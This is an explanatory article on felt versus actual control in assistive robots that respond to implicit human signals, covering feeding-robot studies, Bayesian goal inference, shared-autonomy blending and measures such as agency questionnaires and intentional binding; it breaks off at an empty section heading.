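# Sense of agency and actual control in robots that act on implicit human signals

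## What is the difference between feeling in control and being in control?

The sense of agency is the experience of causing and steering an action and, through it, events in the world. People have it when they lift a cup or switch on a lamp, and they can also have it over a machine. Some assistive robots now respond to things their users do without intending a command, such as chewing, glancing, tensing the face, or producing a brain response to an error. Users sometimes say they feel in control of these robots although they have issued no command. Establishing whether they are actually in control requires separate evidence.

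A feeding robot shows the difference. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that times bites for people who cannot feed themselves. The arm picks up food, moves to a waiting point and then travels towards the mouth. Sensors on the user's glasses and neck register chewing, speech and large head movements. The arm stops during any of these and moves again when they subside. A 47-year-old man with a spinal cord injury tried the system at home and said, "I'm in control of the meal." He had not pressed a button, but his chewing changed what the arm did because the designers had built it to respond that way. This leaves open whether he could have made the arm come when he chose or stopped it at the last moment.

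### What a user can bring about

An implicit signal is behaviour or a bodily response that a machine uses as input even though the person did not mean it as a command. An explicit command is an input that a person makes to direct the machine, such as a button press or an agreed gesture. The difference is why the person moved, which a motion sensor does not record. For example, if a diner being fed by a robot turns her head because a friend has spoken, the movement is an implicit signal, but if she turns it to make the robot hold back the fork, the same movement is an explicit command.

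Felt control is the user's sense of agency over a machine, as reported by the user or estimated with an indirect test. Actual control is what the user can bring about. Actual control has four parts, and a machine can offer some without the others.

The weakest kind of control is influence, which means that the machine would have acted differently if the user had behaved differently, whether or not the user meant it to. A user whose chewing halts the arm has influence over it. Padmanabha and colleagues saw another example in their laboratory sessions. Participants opened their mouths as the food came close, and the movement made the arm stop short, the opposite of what they wanted.

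Steering means making the machine do a chosen thing on purpose. One of the comparison methods in the same study allowed this. The diner turned to a camera on the arm and opened her mouth, and the arm brought the food. The wearable system also allows some steering once a person knows the cues, because they can start talking to make the arm wait or sit still to make it come, but this is awkward. In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' comments. One participant said that delaying the robot took "coming up with something", and others felt that they had to stay "unnaturally still".

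A veto is the power to stop or reverse the machine in time to matter. While gathering data to train the system, the researchers gave six people a button that moved the arm only while they held it down, so they could veto the movement at any point by letting go. The open-mouth method offers no veto, because the arm completes its whole movement once the camera has detected the mouth. With the wearable system, a diner could stop the arm by chewing or talking, but because of accidental stops, the researchers made the arm finish its approach in the home trials once it came within 5 centimetres of the mouth. The change prevented accidental stops over that distance, but it also removed the diner's veto there, leaving only the robot's separate safety features to stop the arm.

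Rule-setting is the user's power to decide the goals, limits or thresholds by which the machine acts. The feeding robot's software estimates how many seconds remain until the next bite, and the arm advances when the estimate is at or below a threshold. The two people who used the robot at home chose the threshold themselves, on a scale from 1 (least assertive) to 5. The man chose 1 without trying any other setting. The woman, who has multiple sclerosis, tried three settings and chose 5. The 15 people in the laboratory comparison could not choose, because the researchers fixed the setting at 3.

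### From teleoperation to implicit control

Roboticists usually arrange control schemes by how much of the deciding falls to the robot. In teleoperation the user directs every movement. In shared autonomy the user's input and the robot's own plan combine into one motion, which in the simplest case is a weighted sum:

combined command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

The arbitration weight α runs from 0 (user only) to 1 (robot only). Full autonomy is the case α = 1.

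Gupta and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the feeding system, add a scheme they call implicit control, in which an autonomous robot does the task and adjusts its behaviour to implicit signals. They include the bite-timing system and a second feeding robot, which reads facial expression, head motion and gaze to adjust its speed and how close it comes.

The weight α does not distinguish implicit control from full autonomy, because it measures where commands come from, and a user can influence a robot without sending any. The feeding study also included a robot that delivered a bite every 45 seconds regardless of what the diner did. This robot and the one that waits for chewing to stop both have α = 1, since the diner sends no movement commands to either. Yet chewing affects the timing of bites only with the robot that waits.

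Gupta and colleagues interpret the sense of control as the user's perception that her behaviour meaningfully influences the robot. This is a fairly narrow sense of control, because a diner can be right that the robot responds to her and still be unable to stop it in the last 5 centimetres. If she only says "I felt in control", it is hard to know whether she means that she could influence the robot, steer it or stop it.

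Felt and actual control can therefore combine in four ways. The examples are illustrations and report no findings.

| Felt control | Actual control | With a feeding robot |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The diner holds a button to bring the arm closer, lets go to stop it, and feels in charge of both. |
| High | Low | The arm runs on a timer that happens to match the diner's pace, and she believes that it responds to her. |
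| Low | High (influence only) | The diner's chewing stops the arm every time, but she puts the pauses down to its programme. |
| Low | Low | The timer brings food in mid-sentence, and the diner knows that she cannot change it. |

The third case is limited to influence because people can hardly steer a machine on purpose through a channel they do not know exists, although they can influence it without knowing.

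### Where the feeling comes from

Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, separate body agency, the feeling of controlling one's own body, from external agency, the feeling of controlling events outside it. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, make much the same distinction and criticise most experiments for neglecting it. The diner has body agency over her jaw, but any control she feels over the arm is external agency and may be faint. According to the 2014 review *From action intentions to action effects*, people rarely have an intense experience of agency and recognise it mostly when something goes wrong. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish senses of intention, initiation and control, and note that people using automated systems mostly credit the initiation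 to the system. This leaves them with a feeling of control over the effects, which can be illusory.

The comparator model, for decades the dominant explanation of the sense of agency, grew out of research on how the brain controls movement. Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert (2000), in *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action*, traced awareness of action to sensory signals from skin and muscles and to the stream of motor commands. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, describe how the brain combines the two. When a person wants to pick up a cup, an inverse model in her nervous system works out the motor commands needed. A forward model uses a copy of these commands, called the efference copy, to predict the sensory results of the movement. The brain then compares the real feedback with the prediction and treats the event as self-caused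 if they match, while a mismatch suggests an outside cause.

In one experiment that Blakemore and colleagues describe, participants moved a robotic arm with the left hand while a second, foam-tipped arm stroked the right palm in step. The experimenters delayed the second arm by up to 300 milliseconds. Longer delays made the touch more ticklish, which follows from the model if a poorer prediction cancels less of the sensation. None of the participants noticed the delay. In another experiment, people made crooked hand movements to draw a straight line on a screen, without knowing it. Blakemore and colleagues conclude that people are largely unaware of such discrepancies as long as they achieve what they intended.

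In this model, the diner's brain sends commands to her jaw and predicts how chewing will feel, and the prediction is correct. Her brain sends no command to the robot, so it has no efference copy from which to predict the arm's approach and no prediction to compare with what she sees. On a strict reading, she should feel agency over her chewing but not over the arm. Older versions of the model exclude the arm even more firmly. According to *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025), they compared the intention with its predicted result, before the effects of the action occurred.

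A defender of the comparator could answer that forward models learn. Blakemore and colleagues use such learning to explain why amputees often lose the ability to move a phantom limb. No movement follows the motor commands, so the forward model eventually stops predicting any. Similarly, a practised user's forward model might learn to predict the arm's pause as a result of chewing. This is a conjecture, and it could only cover signals that begin with a motor command, which excludes the brain's response to an error.

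Wegner and Wheatley argue in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) that the feeling of control is an inference. People feel that they willed an event when they think of it shortly beforehand (priority), the thought fits what happens (consistency) and the event has no other apparent cause (exclusivity). In their example, someone in a park on a windless day thinks that a tree limb is about to move, and it does. If this happened again at the next thought, the person would begin to feel responsible for the movement. Seeing a lumberjack at the tree would remove that feeling, because he would be another possible cause.

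In a test of priority, 51 students each shared a computer mouse with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. The pair moved a cursor over a picture of small objects and stopped it every half-minute or so. The student heard the name of an object, such as a swan, through headphones, and on some trials the partner forced the cursor to stop on that object. The students rated these forced stops 52% intended on average, against 56% for stops that the partner left to them. Ratings of forced stops were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or one second after. The data are limited, though, because the partner often could not force the stop and only eight students had usable ratings at all four intervals.

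A later experiment comes closer to the diner's position because the participants kept still. In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman had students face a mirror with their arms hidden under a smock while a helper behind them reached forward, so that the helper's arms appeared where their own would be. Sixteen students heard each instruction to the helper, such as to wave hello with the right hand, and seventeen heard nothing. On a scale from 1 to 7 for control and conscious willing, those who heard the instructions averaged 3.00 and the others averaged 2.05. So foreknowledge alone raised felt control in people who had no actual control and had been told not to move. Felt control did not rise far, since 3.00 is below the middle of the scale. A robot's arm also lacks the advantage of appearing where the user's own arm would be.

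How much control the diner feels depends heavily on what she was thinking. If she has swallowed and is thinking of the next bite when the arm starts moving, priority and consistency hold. Exclusivity is doubtful, because the motorised arm is an obvious alternative cause. She should feel some control, and more when the robot's own part is easy to overlook. But she should feel just as much control if a timer started the arm just after the same thought. And if she is deep in conversation and the arm moves because she falls silent, she should feel no control, even though her behaviour triggered it. Dowsers similarly move the rod with their own wrists but report that it moves by itself. Wegner and Wheatley attribute this to the difficulty of tracing the rod's motion back to the hands.

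The two-step account, which dates from 2008 and is restated in *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013), holds that both the comparator theory and Wegner's theory fail to separate the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling is an automatic registration of whether one is the agent, and it requires no concepts. The judgement is a belief about who did it, based on context and background knowledge as well as the feeling. The comparator may explain the feeling in many cases but cannot explain the judgement, while Wegner's theory may explain the judgement but not the feeling. An inference after the event also comes too late to help a nervous system distinguish its own effects from everything else as they happen, which even crickets can do, though they probably have no concepts.

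In place of a single mechanism, Synofzik and colleagues propose that the brain combines many cues and weights each by its reliability. They borrow the idea from research on perception, where the usual rule for the weight of cue i is

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ (1/σⱼ²)

with σ² standing for the cue's variance, or noisiness. Motor predictions normally weigh most because they are fast and precise. If they are absent, the other weights must grow, since the weights add up to one. Synofzik and colleagues cite the mirror experiment as evidence that motor predictions are not necessary for an experience of agency. They also point to an experiment in which a priming sound changed people's estimates of the time between a movement and its effect, and changed them most when the movement was passive. They are cautious about this second result, because such estimates may reflect causality in general and not agency.

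Some researchers still defend the comparator. *Commentary on Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen* (2009) argues that the case of G.L., which has been used as evidence against the comparator, in fact supports it. A 2026 review, *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, treats the comparator and Wegner's inference as complementary, and says that how much each contributes depends on the level of processing and the kind of judgement a task requires.

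On the two-step account, the diner could still feel in control without a motor prediction. Her feeling of agency would depend on the remaining cues, such as seeing the arm stop as she starts to chew and finding the result pleasant. Her judgement of agency would also depend on what she knows about the machine. Padmanabha and colleagues gave their laboratory participants three practice trials to show that speaking, chewing and large head movements pause the arm. Someone who has learned this can judge that she controls the robot even if she feels little control at the time. Telling two people different things about the same robot could therefore change their judgements without changing their influence over it.

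### Predictions that rest on goals and outcomes

A simpler way to do without a motor prediction is to compare the outcome with what the person wanted. Wen and colleagues suggest this for partly automated cars. A driver's sensory predictions usually do not quite match the car's motion, so a higher-level comparison between the car's movement and the driver's intention may sustain the sense of agency.

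Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, tested the two comparisons against each other. In each of two experiments, 16 people made a quick pen stroke on a tablet to hit a target on a screen. A cover hid their arms and the cursor was invisible during the stroke, so they could judge their success only by the feel of the movement and the target's colour, which was green for a hit and red for a miss. On some trials the experimenters showed green after a near miss or red after a hit. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they felt for the colour.

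Ratings were high after green and low after red, and whether the stroke had really hit the target made little or no difference. If the feeling of control came from matching feedback to a motor prediction, ratings should have been high whenever the colour was correct, including when red correctly showed a miss. Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one model over another, exceeded 10⁹⁰ in favour of the goal-based model in every main comparison.

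That is overwhelming support within this task, but other explanations remain possible. People like to take credit for pleasant results such as a hit, so a self-serving bias would produce the same pattern. The experiments also did not establish whether participants noticed their own errors. And every participant made a movement, whereas the diner makes no movement to bring the arm. Extending the result to her is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, because if motor predictions add so little when they are available, their absence should make little difference.

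On the goal-based view, how much control she feels should depend on whether the bites come when she wants them. She should feel less control when a responsive robot brings food while she is still talking, even though her chewing affects the arm as much as before. If a timer happens to bring bites when she wants them, she should feel more control, although she has no influence over it.

The meaning of "wants" here is still unsettled. Aarts et al. (2005) wrote that feelings of causation emerge when an effect corresponds to the one "expected or desired", but a timer can make an effect expected without making it desired. One participant in the feeding study found the 45-second robot "easier to anticipate" but may not have welcomed its bites. If expectation is enough, a regular timer should make people feel some control even when it interrupts them. Schreiner and colleagues did not separate intentions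 from expectations either.

The feeding study's timer also cannot isolate the effect of influence, because it took away participants' influence and failed to meet their goals at the same time. None of the 15 laboratory participants thought it delivered food at the right time when they ate alone. A timer set to each diner's own pace would remove their influence but still meet their goals.

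## How does a robot turn behaviour that is not a command into action?

A robot turns implicit signals into action in five steps. Sensors record part of what a person does. Software condenses the recording into a few numbers, called features. In the inference step, a model uses the features to estimate what the person wants or is about to do. A decision rule converts the estimate into an instruction, and the motors carry it out.

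*GUIDER* (2026), a paper on remotely operated robot arms, stresses that estimating what a user is trying to grasp and choosing how the robot should intervene are separate problems. Most earlier systems handle them together. A robot can estimate the user's goal correctly and still intervene badly, and a cautious rule for intervening can limit the harm when the estimate is poor.

### Predicting the next bite

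WAFFLE, the bite-timing system that Padmanabha and colleagues built, illustrates the whole process from behaviour to action. During development, fourteen volunteers each wore four motion sensors, two on a pair of glasses and two in earbuds, and a microphone that picks up vibrations from the throat, while a camera on the robot filmed them. The final system uses only the throat microphone and one motion sensor on the glasses. The researchers dropped the other motion sensors because they gave nearly the same signals, and the camera because it lost the face when a diner turned away and its picture shifted whenever the robot's arm moved.

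Later steps cannot recover information that the sensors do not capture. The throat microphone does not register sounds in the room, which protects privacy and lets the system work in a noisy restaurant, but the system therefore cannot detect when a dining companion is speaking. One laboratory participant sometimes wanted to wait for the other person to finish before taking a bite, but the arm moved forward when the participant sat quietly to listen.

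The model's sensors also do not record eye movements, although the decisions it learned from depended partly on them. Six of the 14 volunteers drove the arm themselves with a button. The other eight believed the robot was autonomous, but a researcher was secretly driving it according to written rules. When a volunteer ate alone, the rule with the highest priority was to move the arm forward if the volunteer glanced at the robot, even while chewing.

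Every half-second, the software splits the latest second of data into two halves. For each half, it computes six statistics, such as the maximum, mean and standard deviation, for each of four signals (acceleration along three axes and throat vibration), giving 48 features in total. Such short windows let the arm react quickly, but they don't show when the last bite came or how long the diner has been talking. A diner who stops for a second to think can produce nearly the same features as one who has finished talking. One participant, who described pausing between ideas, felt that the robot was "smothering me with food".

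A small neural network estimates the number of seconds until the next bite from the 48 features. The researchers trained it on the actual time before the food reached the feeding position, capped at 10 seconds. They decided against training it to predict "stop" or "go" directly because people's button presses were too inconsistent. The same person might advance the arm while still chewing one time and wait until they had finished the next.

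In each test, the network was trained on 13 people and predicted the bites of the fourteenth, with each person left out once. Its predictions were wrong by 2.83 seconds on average. Always guessing the average time in the training data gave an error of 3.25 seconds, so the sensors reduced the error by about 13%, a small gain on a scale that ends at 10 seconds. The network predicts when a bite will arrive, which does not always match when the diner wants one, especially in the eight sessions where a researcher chose the moment.

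### From a prediction to a movement

The decision rule compares the prediction with the threshold, τ. If τ is 6 seconds, the arm stays still when the prediction is 7 seconds and moves when it is 5. Raising τ makes the robot more assertive because the arm then moves at longer predictions too.

Padmanabha and colleagues compared these decisions with the button presses of the six volunteers who had driven the arm themselves. With τ fixed at 6 seconds, the rule agreed with what the volunteer was doing 67% of the time. With a personal threshold for each volunteer, agreement rose to 70%. The researchers chose these personal thresholds afterwards to best fit each person's data, so diners could expect 70% agreement if they all found their ideal setting.

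As a baseline, a robot that always moved would have agreed with the volunteers 0.40 of the time, which means that they held the button down about 40% of the time. A robot that never moved would therefore have scored about 0.60 while serving no food. A fairer measure, which gives credit only for getting both the stops and the starts right, runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for no relationship. WAFFLE scored 0.65 on it with the fixed threshold and 0.67 with personal ones, so the rule does follow what people chose to do, but loosely.

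The result also depends heavily on τ. Agreement was 0.61 at 4 seconds and 0.67 at 6, but dropped to 0.55 at 7 and 0.47 at 8, which is worse than never moving. As the researchers point out, these numbers don't measure whether the bites came at a good time. Many timings can suit the same diner, and a robot can deviate from the timing of a volunteer's button presses without annoying anyone.

The system makes a new decision every half-second, so a single wrong one moves the arm only briefly. An error that persists matters more. If the sensors miss quiet chewing, as one participant reported, the arm can travel all the way to the person's mouth while they still have food in it.

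A correct decision can still lead to a bad movement. The laboratory robot carried food to a point that the researchers had recorded by guiding the arm there by hand, so a well-timed bite could miss if the diner's mouth had moved. The robot in the home trials located the mouth itself. The movement can also change the behaviour it depends on. The approaching food made diners open their mouths, and that signal stopped the arm before it reached them.

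The chain can also work well with behaviour nobody planned for. In one home trial, the arm paused when the diner sneezed, presumably because a sneeze moves the head and throat much as talking and chewing do.

### Adjusting speed and distance

CRAFTT, which Tsakona and Demiris developed at Imperial College London, changes how the arm advances, whereas WAFFLE controls only whether it does. As Gupta and colleagues describe it, a colour and depth camera films the diner, and software extracts small facial movements, head motion and gaze features. The system treats these as signs of comfort or stress and compares them with the same person's baseline, so that a naturally stern face does not count as distress.

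When the signs depart from the baseline, CRAFTT recalculates how fast the food approaches and how far from the face it stops, searching for the combination that best balances comfort, efficiency and physical strain. These aims conflict because food that stops further away may feel less intrusive but makes the diner lean further to reach it, and a gentler approach makes the meal longer. Deciding how much each aim counts is a form of rule-setting, whether the designer or the diner does it.

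The weak point is inferring feelings from facial expressions. A diner may frown at the taste of the food or at something a friend has said, and the camera records the same frown as if the arm had come too close. Some people who need help with eating also have involuntary spasms, which move the head and face for reasons unrelated to the robot. The 26 people who tried CRAFTT had no motor impairments, so their results do not show how well it works for people with spasms.

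Another drawback of continuous adjustment is that the arm may behave differently from one bite to the next. *FEAST* (2025), a mealtime robot that users can personalise, was informed by the views of people with disabilities. They wanted a system that adapts from meal to meal, but with changes transparent enough for them to understand and predict what it would do.

### Inferring which object a person wants

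WAFFLE and CRAFTT each have one known goal, bringing food to the mouth. A robot that helps someone pick things up from a table must also infer which object the person wants. Gaze is a natural signal for this because people usually look at an object before they reach for it, and many people who cannot move their arms can still move their eyes. *Intent at a Glance* (2026) combines gaze with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, to guide how a robot handles objects.

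A common method of inference starts with a list of possible goals and gives each one a probability, known as the robot's belief. The software then updates the belief by Bayes' rule whenever the person does something. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, use this form:

new belief in a goal ∝ probability of the behaviour given that goal × old belief in the goal

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; the software rescales the results so that they add up to one.

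Suppose that a cup and a bowl stand on a table and the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. The designers assume that a person who wants the cup directs 70% of her glances at it, and that a person who wants the bowl directs only 30% of hers at the cup. After one glance at the cup, the belief in the cup is

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.70

Each further glance at the cup multiplies the odds by 7/3.

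| Glances at the cup | Odds, cup to bowl | Belief in the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 7 : 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 49 : 9 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 343 : 27 | 0.93 |

If the robot acts once a belief is at least 0.9, it reaches for the cup after the third glance, whether the person wanted the cup or was looking at a crack in it. The calculation also treats the three glances as independent evidence, although a crack that attracts the eye once will probably attract it again.

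The calculation assumes that the person wants one of the two objects. Suppose she wants neither and glances at the cup or the bowl at random. A glance at one cancels a glance at the other, and the robot waits until one object is three glances ahead. Random glances always produce such a lead eventually, after nine glances on average. The robot then fetches an object she does not want, with a belief of 0.93 that she wants it.

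Designers can make the robot less likely to act on idle glances by adding "wants nothing" to the list of possibilities. Suppose the three possibilities start out equally likely and a person who wants nothing looks at each object half the time. Three glances at the cup then raise the robot's estimate that the person wants it to only 0.69, and it takes seven in a row to pass 0.9. Designers can also keep the original two-item list and raise the threshold for acting from 0.9 to 0.99. One object must then receive six more glances than the other, instead of three more, and a person looking idly triggers the robot after 36 glances on average.

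However, a robot that waits until it is confident of the user's goal helps less. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested a robot that assisted only when it had a confident prediction of which piece of food the user wanted. It took 29.4 seconds on average to first reach the required confidence, and it assisted only 31% of the time. The paper's alternative gave help that suited several goals at once, such as turning the fork the right way and moving it towards all the food on the plate. With it, users finished faster and needed less joystick input.

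The same inference works with a joystick, which is what Liu and colleagues used. When a user pushes the stick to the left, the push is an explicit command about direction. The software also uses it as evidence about the destination, which the user has not stated, so in that respect the push is an implicit signal. To obtain the probabilities, Liu and colleagues assume that people mostly choose movements that bring the arm closer to their goal without much effort:

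probability of an action given a goal ∝ exp(k × (progress towards the goal − cost of effort))

A larger constant k means a stronger assumption that people follow the best course. That assumption is reasonable for someone steering an arm towards a cup, but it fits idle behaviour badly because the formula treats every input as an attempt to reach something on the list.

### Brain responses to errors

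An error-related potential can show that something went wrong after a robot acts, whereas the signals described so far suggest what a person wants beforehand. It is a change in the brain's electrical activity that occurs within a fraction of a second after a person notices an error, including one made by a machine. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record it through electrodes on the scalp. Gupta and colleagues class it among the involuntary signals that roboticists have used to inform a robot's actions, and one of their examples is a 2025 study by Omer and colleagues on helping a mobile robot detect and avoid obstacles.

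The robot can use the potential as a correction signal in the same Bayesian calculation. Suppose it has started towards the cup with a belief of 0.93 when a detector reports an error response, and that the detector does this 80% of the time when the robot is heading for the wrong object and 20% of the time when it is heading for the right one. The report divides the odds in favour of the cup by four. The belief falls to 0.76, which is below 0.9, so the robot stops. A second report would lower the belief to 0.44, and the bowl would become the more likely goal.

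These detection rates are made up, but they illustrate a general difficulty. If the robot makes a mistake in one movement out of ten, the detector will correctly flag 8 movements in every 100 and wrongly flag 18. More than two-thirds of its alarms would be false, and a robot that reversed at each alarm would mostly be undoing correct movements.

The signal also carries little detail. If the only objects on the table are a cup and a bowl, evidence against the cup is evidence for the bowl, but with ten objects it leaves nine other candidates. The signal also depends on the user noticing the error, so it offers no protection while the user is looking elsewhere.

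### Blending the robot's command with the user's

In shared autonomy, the arbitration weight α sets how much of the combined command comes from the robot. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) states this blending rule for velocity commands. Suppose the user's joystick command is to move right at full speed, towards the bowl, while the robot's command is to move left at full speed, towards the cup. With α at 0.2, the arm moves right at 60% of full speed. At 0.5, the two commands cancel and the arm stands still. At 0.8, the arm moves left at 60% of full speed, although the user is still pushing fully right.

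Collier and colleagues note that many systems raise α as the robot becomes more confident in the inferred goal. This gives the user the most help when the robot is most likely to be right, as long as higher confidence means higher accuracy. But the confidence is calculated by the same model that infers the goal, so the model's mistakes affect both. Three idle glances produce the same confidence of 0.93 as three purposeful ones. When the robot infers the wrong goal, it therefore takes more control from the user the more confident it is.

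In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the user's share of control begins to fall once the belief in a goal exceeds 0.6, and it falls further as the arm gets closer to the goal. In the cup example, with the arm already near the cup, this scheme would lower the user's share a quarter of the way from its normal value to its minimum after one glance, about 60% of the way after two, and about 80% after three.

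Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, produced such an error on purpose. Eighteen people used a joystick to guide an arm to an object that stood behind and between two others. One of the control methods had only the two front objects on its list of goals. It calculated its confidence in each as

confidence = 0.3 × agreement with the user's command + 0.7 × e^(−distance to the object)

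Confidence depends mostly on distance, so it grows as the arm approaches an object, whatever the user intends. The other term did little to correct this, because for most of the way a push towards the hidden target was also roughly a push towards the objects in front of it. The robot's confidence in a wrong goal was always high. It kept switching between the two wrong goals, and one participant thought it was stuck in "an infinite loop". According to Belsare and colleagues, users could overcome the robot only because α never rose above 0.8. Their method uses a camera on the robot's wrist to build the list of goals from the objects in view, which restores the missing target if the software counts the objects correctly.

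Blending the user's command with the robot's can fail even when both are good. If the user steers left around an obstacle ahead and the robot steers right, an equal blend goes straight into it. Javdani and colleagues criticise blending because it combines two decisions without evaluating the resulting movement.

The blending rule also doesn't specify what the robot does when the user stops giving input. In Collier and colleagues' system, the arm moves only while the user is working the joystick, so letting go stops it. In Liu and colleagues' system, letting go gives the robot full control, on the assumption that the user has seen where the arm is heading and approves. If the arm were heading towards the wrong object and the user let go in alarm, it would stop in the first system but keep going in the second.

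## How are the feeling of control and workload measured?

Researchers measure how much control a user feels by asking her or by estimating it indirectly, usually from her judgement of how much time passed between an action and its effect. They measure workload similarly, with questionnaires and indirect signs such as slower reactions. The user's actual control is easier to establish. For example, whether a robot arm stops when she lets go of the joystick depends on the software, and an engineer can find out without asking her.

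*How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (2023), a review of 161 papers on human-computer interaction, found that researchers often use "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, with meanings that range from the experience of causing an outcome to a person's material influence on a situation. A claim that a design "increased agency" may therefore refer to felt control or actual control, and readers have to check the study's questions or task to find out which.

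### Questionnaires about control

Robotics researchers have borrowed from *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017), a questionnaire about the feeling of control in life generally. People rate 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements express control, such as "I am in full control of what I do", and others express its absence, such as "Nothing I do is actually voluntary". None concerns a particular machine or event.

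The answers of the first 236 participants fell into two groups, which Tapal and colleagues named positive and negative agency. The correlation between the two scores was −0.39, so each accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other. Negative agency seems closer to helplessness than to a lack of control, so a researcher who asks only whether people felt in control could miss that some also felt helpless.

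When 91 of the participants filled in the questionnaire again two months later, their scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.78 for positive agency and 0.74 for negative agency. This stability is appropriate for a measure of a lasting trait, but it makes the scale a poor choice for comparing two robots in a single session. Researchers could still use it in such a study to check whether people who generally feel in control give every robot a higher rating. Tapal and colleagues collected their data in Hebrew and warned that an English version would need its own validation.

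Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) adapted the scale in *Preserving Sense of Agency* to compare robots. Their six questions about a specific machine covered control, intention, the predictability of outcomes, free will, decision making and responsibility. Twenty-one people watched a video of a household robot, read descriptions of four versions that differed in who programmed or drove them, and rated each version from 1 to 5. Because they never used any of the robots, their answers are judgements about what using one would be like, which people can make without any feeling of agency at the time.

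Yang and colleagues report a Cronbach's α of 0.847 for their six questions. This figure describes how strongly the answers to different questions go together. In its standardised form, for k questions with an average correlation r between them, it is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With six questions, an α of 0.847 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.48 between questions. Twelve questions with the same average correlation would give an α of 0.92, even though the individual questions would be no better. A high α also doesn't show that the questions are about control, because six questions about how much people liked the robot could correlate just as strongly.

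Averaging the answers can hide important differences. Suppose a diner rates a robot that brings a bite every 45 seconds. She gives it 5 for predictability and 2 on each of the other five questions. She then rates a robot that responds to her chewing in ways she cannot foresee. She gives it 1 for predictability, 2 for responsibility and 3 on each of the other four. Both robots average 2.5, but she felt more control over the second and found the first easier to predict.

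Other researchers write statements for a specific task. In a study of machine-assisted reaching, Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, used four, including "I felt as if I were controlling the movement of the cursor." Another began "The cursor moved just like I wanted it to", which participants could answer by rating their satisfaction rather than their control. A diner could truthfully agree with the same statement about the feeding arm if it moved on a timer that happened to suit her. Endo and colleagues also point out that all four statements were positive, so participants who tend to agree with whatever they read would have scored high. That bias raises overall scores more than it affects comparisons between conditions rated by the same people.

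The shortest measure is a single statement such as "I felt in control". It takes seconds to answer and suits people who tire easily or find forms hard to fill in. But researchers cannot calculate Cronbach's α from one item. Separate statements about influence, steering and veto (for veto, "I could have stopped the arm at any time") would show which kind of control the person had in mind. The answers would still record what the user believes, which may be wrong.

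People can misunderstand even a simple question about control. In *The development of a sense of control scale*, Dong, Sandberg and colleagues (2015) asked 35 people to create their own scales for rating control while they moved a cursor to a remembered target. A computer interfered with the cursor to varying degrees. The scales had between 3 and 20 steps, most often six. One participant rated the difficulty of the task instead of control, and the researchers discarded those data. For the others, each step up on a six-step scale corresponded to the cursor ending 43% to 46% closer to the target. The interference reduced both actual control and accuracy, so the result doesn't show which of the two they were rating.

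Comparing several conditions introduces another bias. Wen and colleagues explain that people who notice an experiment has different conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they feel much the same in each. For example, a participant who tries three robots in a row may spread out her ratings because she assumes the researchers expect a difference.

### Intentional binding step by step

Intentional binding is the tendency to judge the interval between one's voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was. Researchers use it to estimate felt control without mentioning control to participants, so participants have less opportunity to report satisfaction instead of control or to guess what answer the experimenters want.

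In the simpler version, the participant presses a button when she chooses and hears a tone after, say, 250 milliseconds. She then estimates the interval, and repeats this over many trials. Suppose her estimates average 200 milliseconds. She may underestimate all short intervals, so this average alone isn't evidence of binding. The researchers need a baseline, such as trials in which an experimenter pushes her finger down onto the button. If her estimates average 240 milliseconds in those trials, the binding score is 240 − 200 = 40 milliseconds. If the baseline were instead two tones, and she judged the gap between them to be 260 milliseconds, the score would be 60. The choice of baseline can thus change the score by half even if she experiences her own presses in the same way.

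The older version uses a clock whose hand goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds. Participants report where the hand was when they pressed the button or when they heard the tone, first with each event on its own and then with the press causing the tone. In this invented example, the tone follows the press by 250 milliseconds, and a minus sign means that the participant placed the event too early:

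| Event | Error when it occurs alone | Error when the press causes the tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −10 ms | +10 ms | 20 ms later |
| Tone | +5 ms | −45 ms | 50 ms earlier |

The binding score is 70 milliseconds, the total amount by which the perceived times of the press and the tone have shifted towards each other. The clock method shows which event's perceived time shifted, but participants have to keep watching the clock, so it can't be used with most tasks that require them to look elsewhere.

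The effects in real experiments are often small. In *Revisiting the link between body and agency* (Zopf, Polito and Moore, 2018), 30 people pressed a hidden button while watching a virtual hand or ball that moved either with their finger or in the opposite direction. A tone followed after 100, 250 or 400 milliseconds. Participants' estimates of this delay averaged 199 milliseconds when the movements matched and 219 when they did not. The researchers needed 60 trials per person in each condition to find this 20-millisecond difference. Questionnaire ratings of agency did not differ reliably between matching and opposite movements.

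### What does binding measure?

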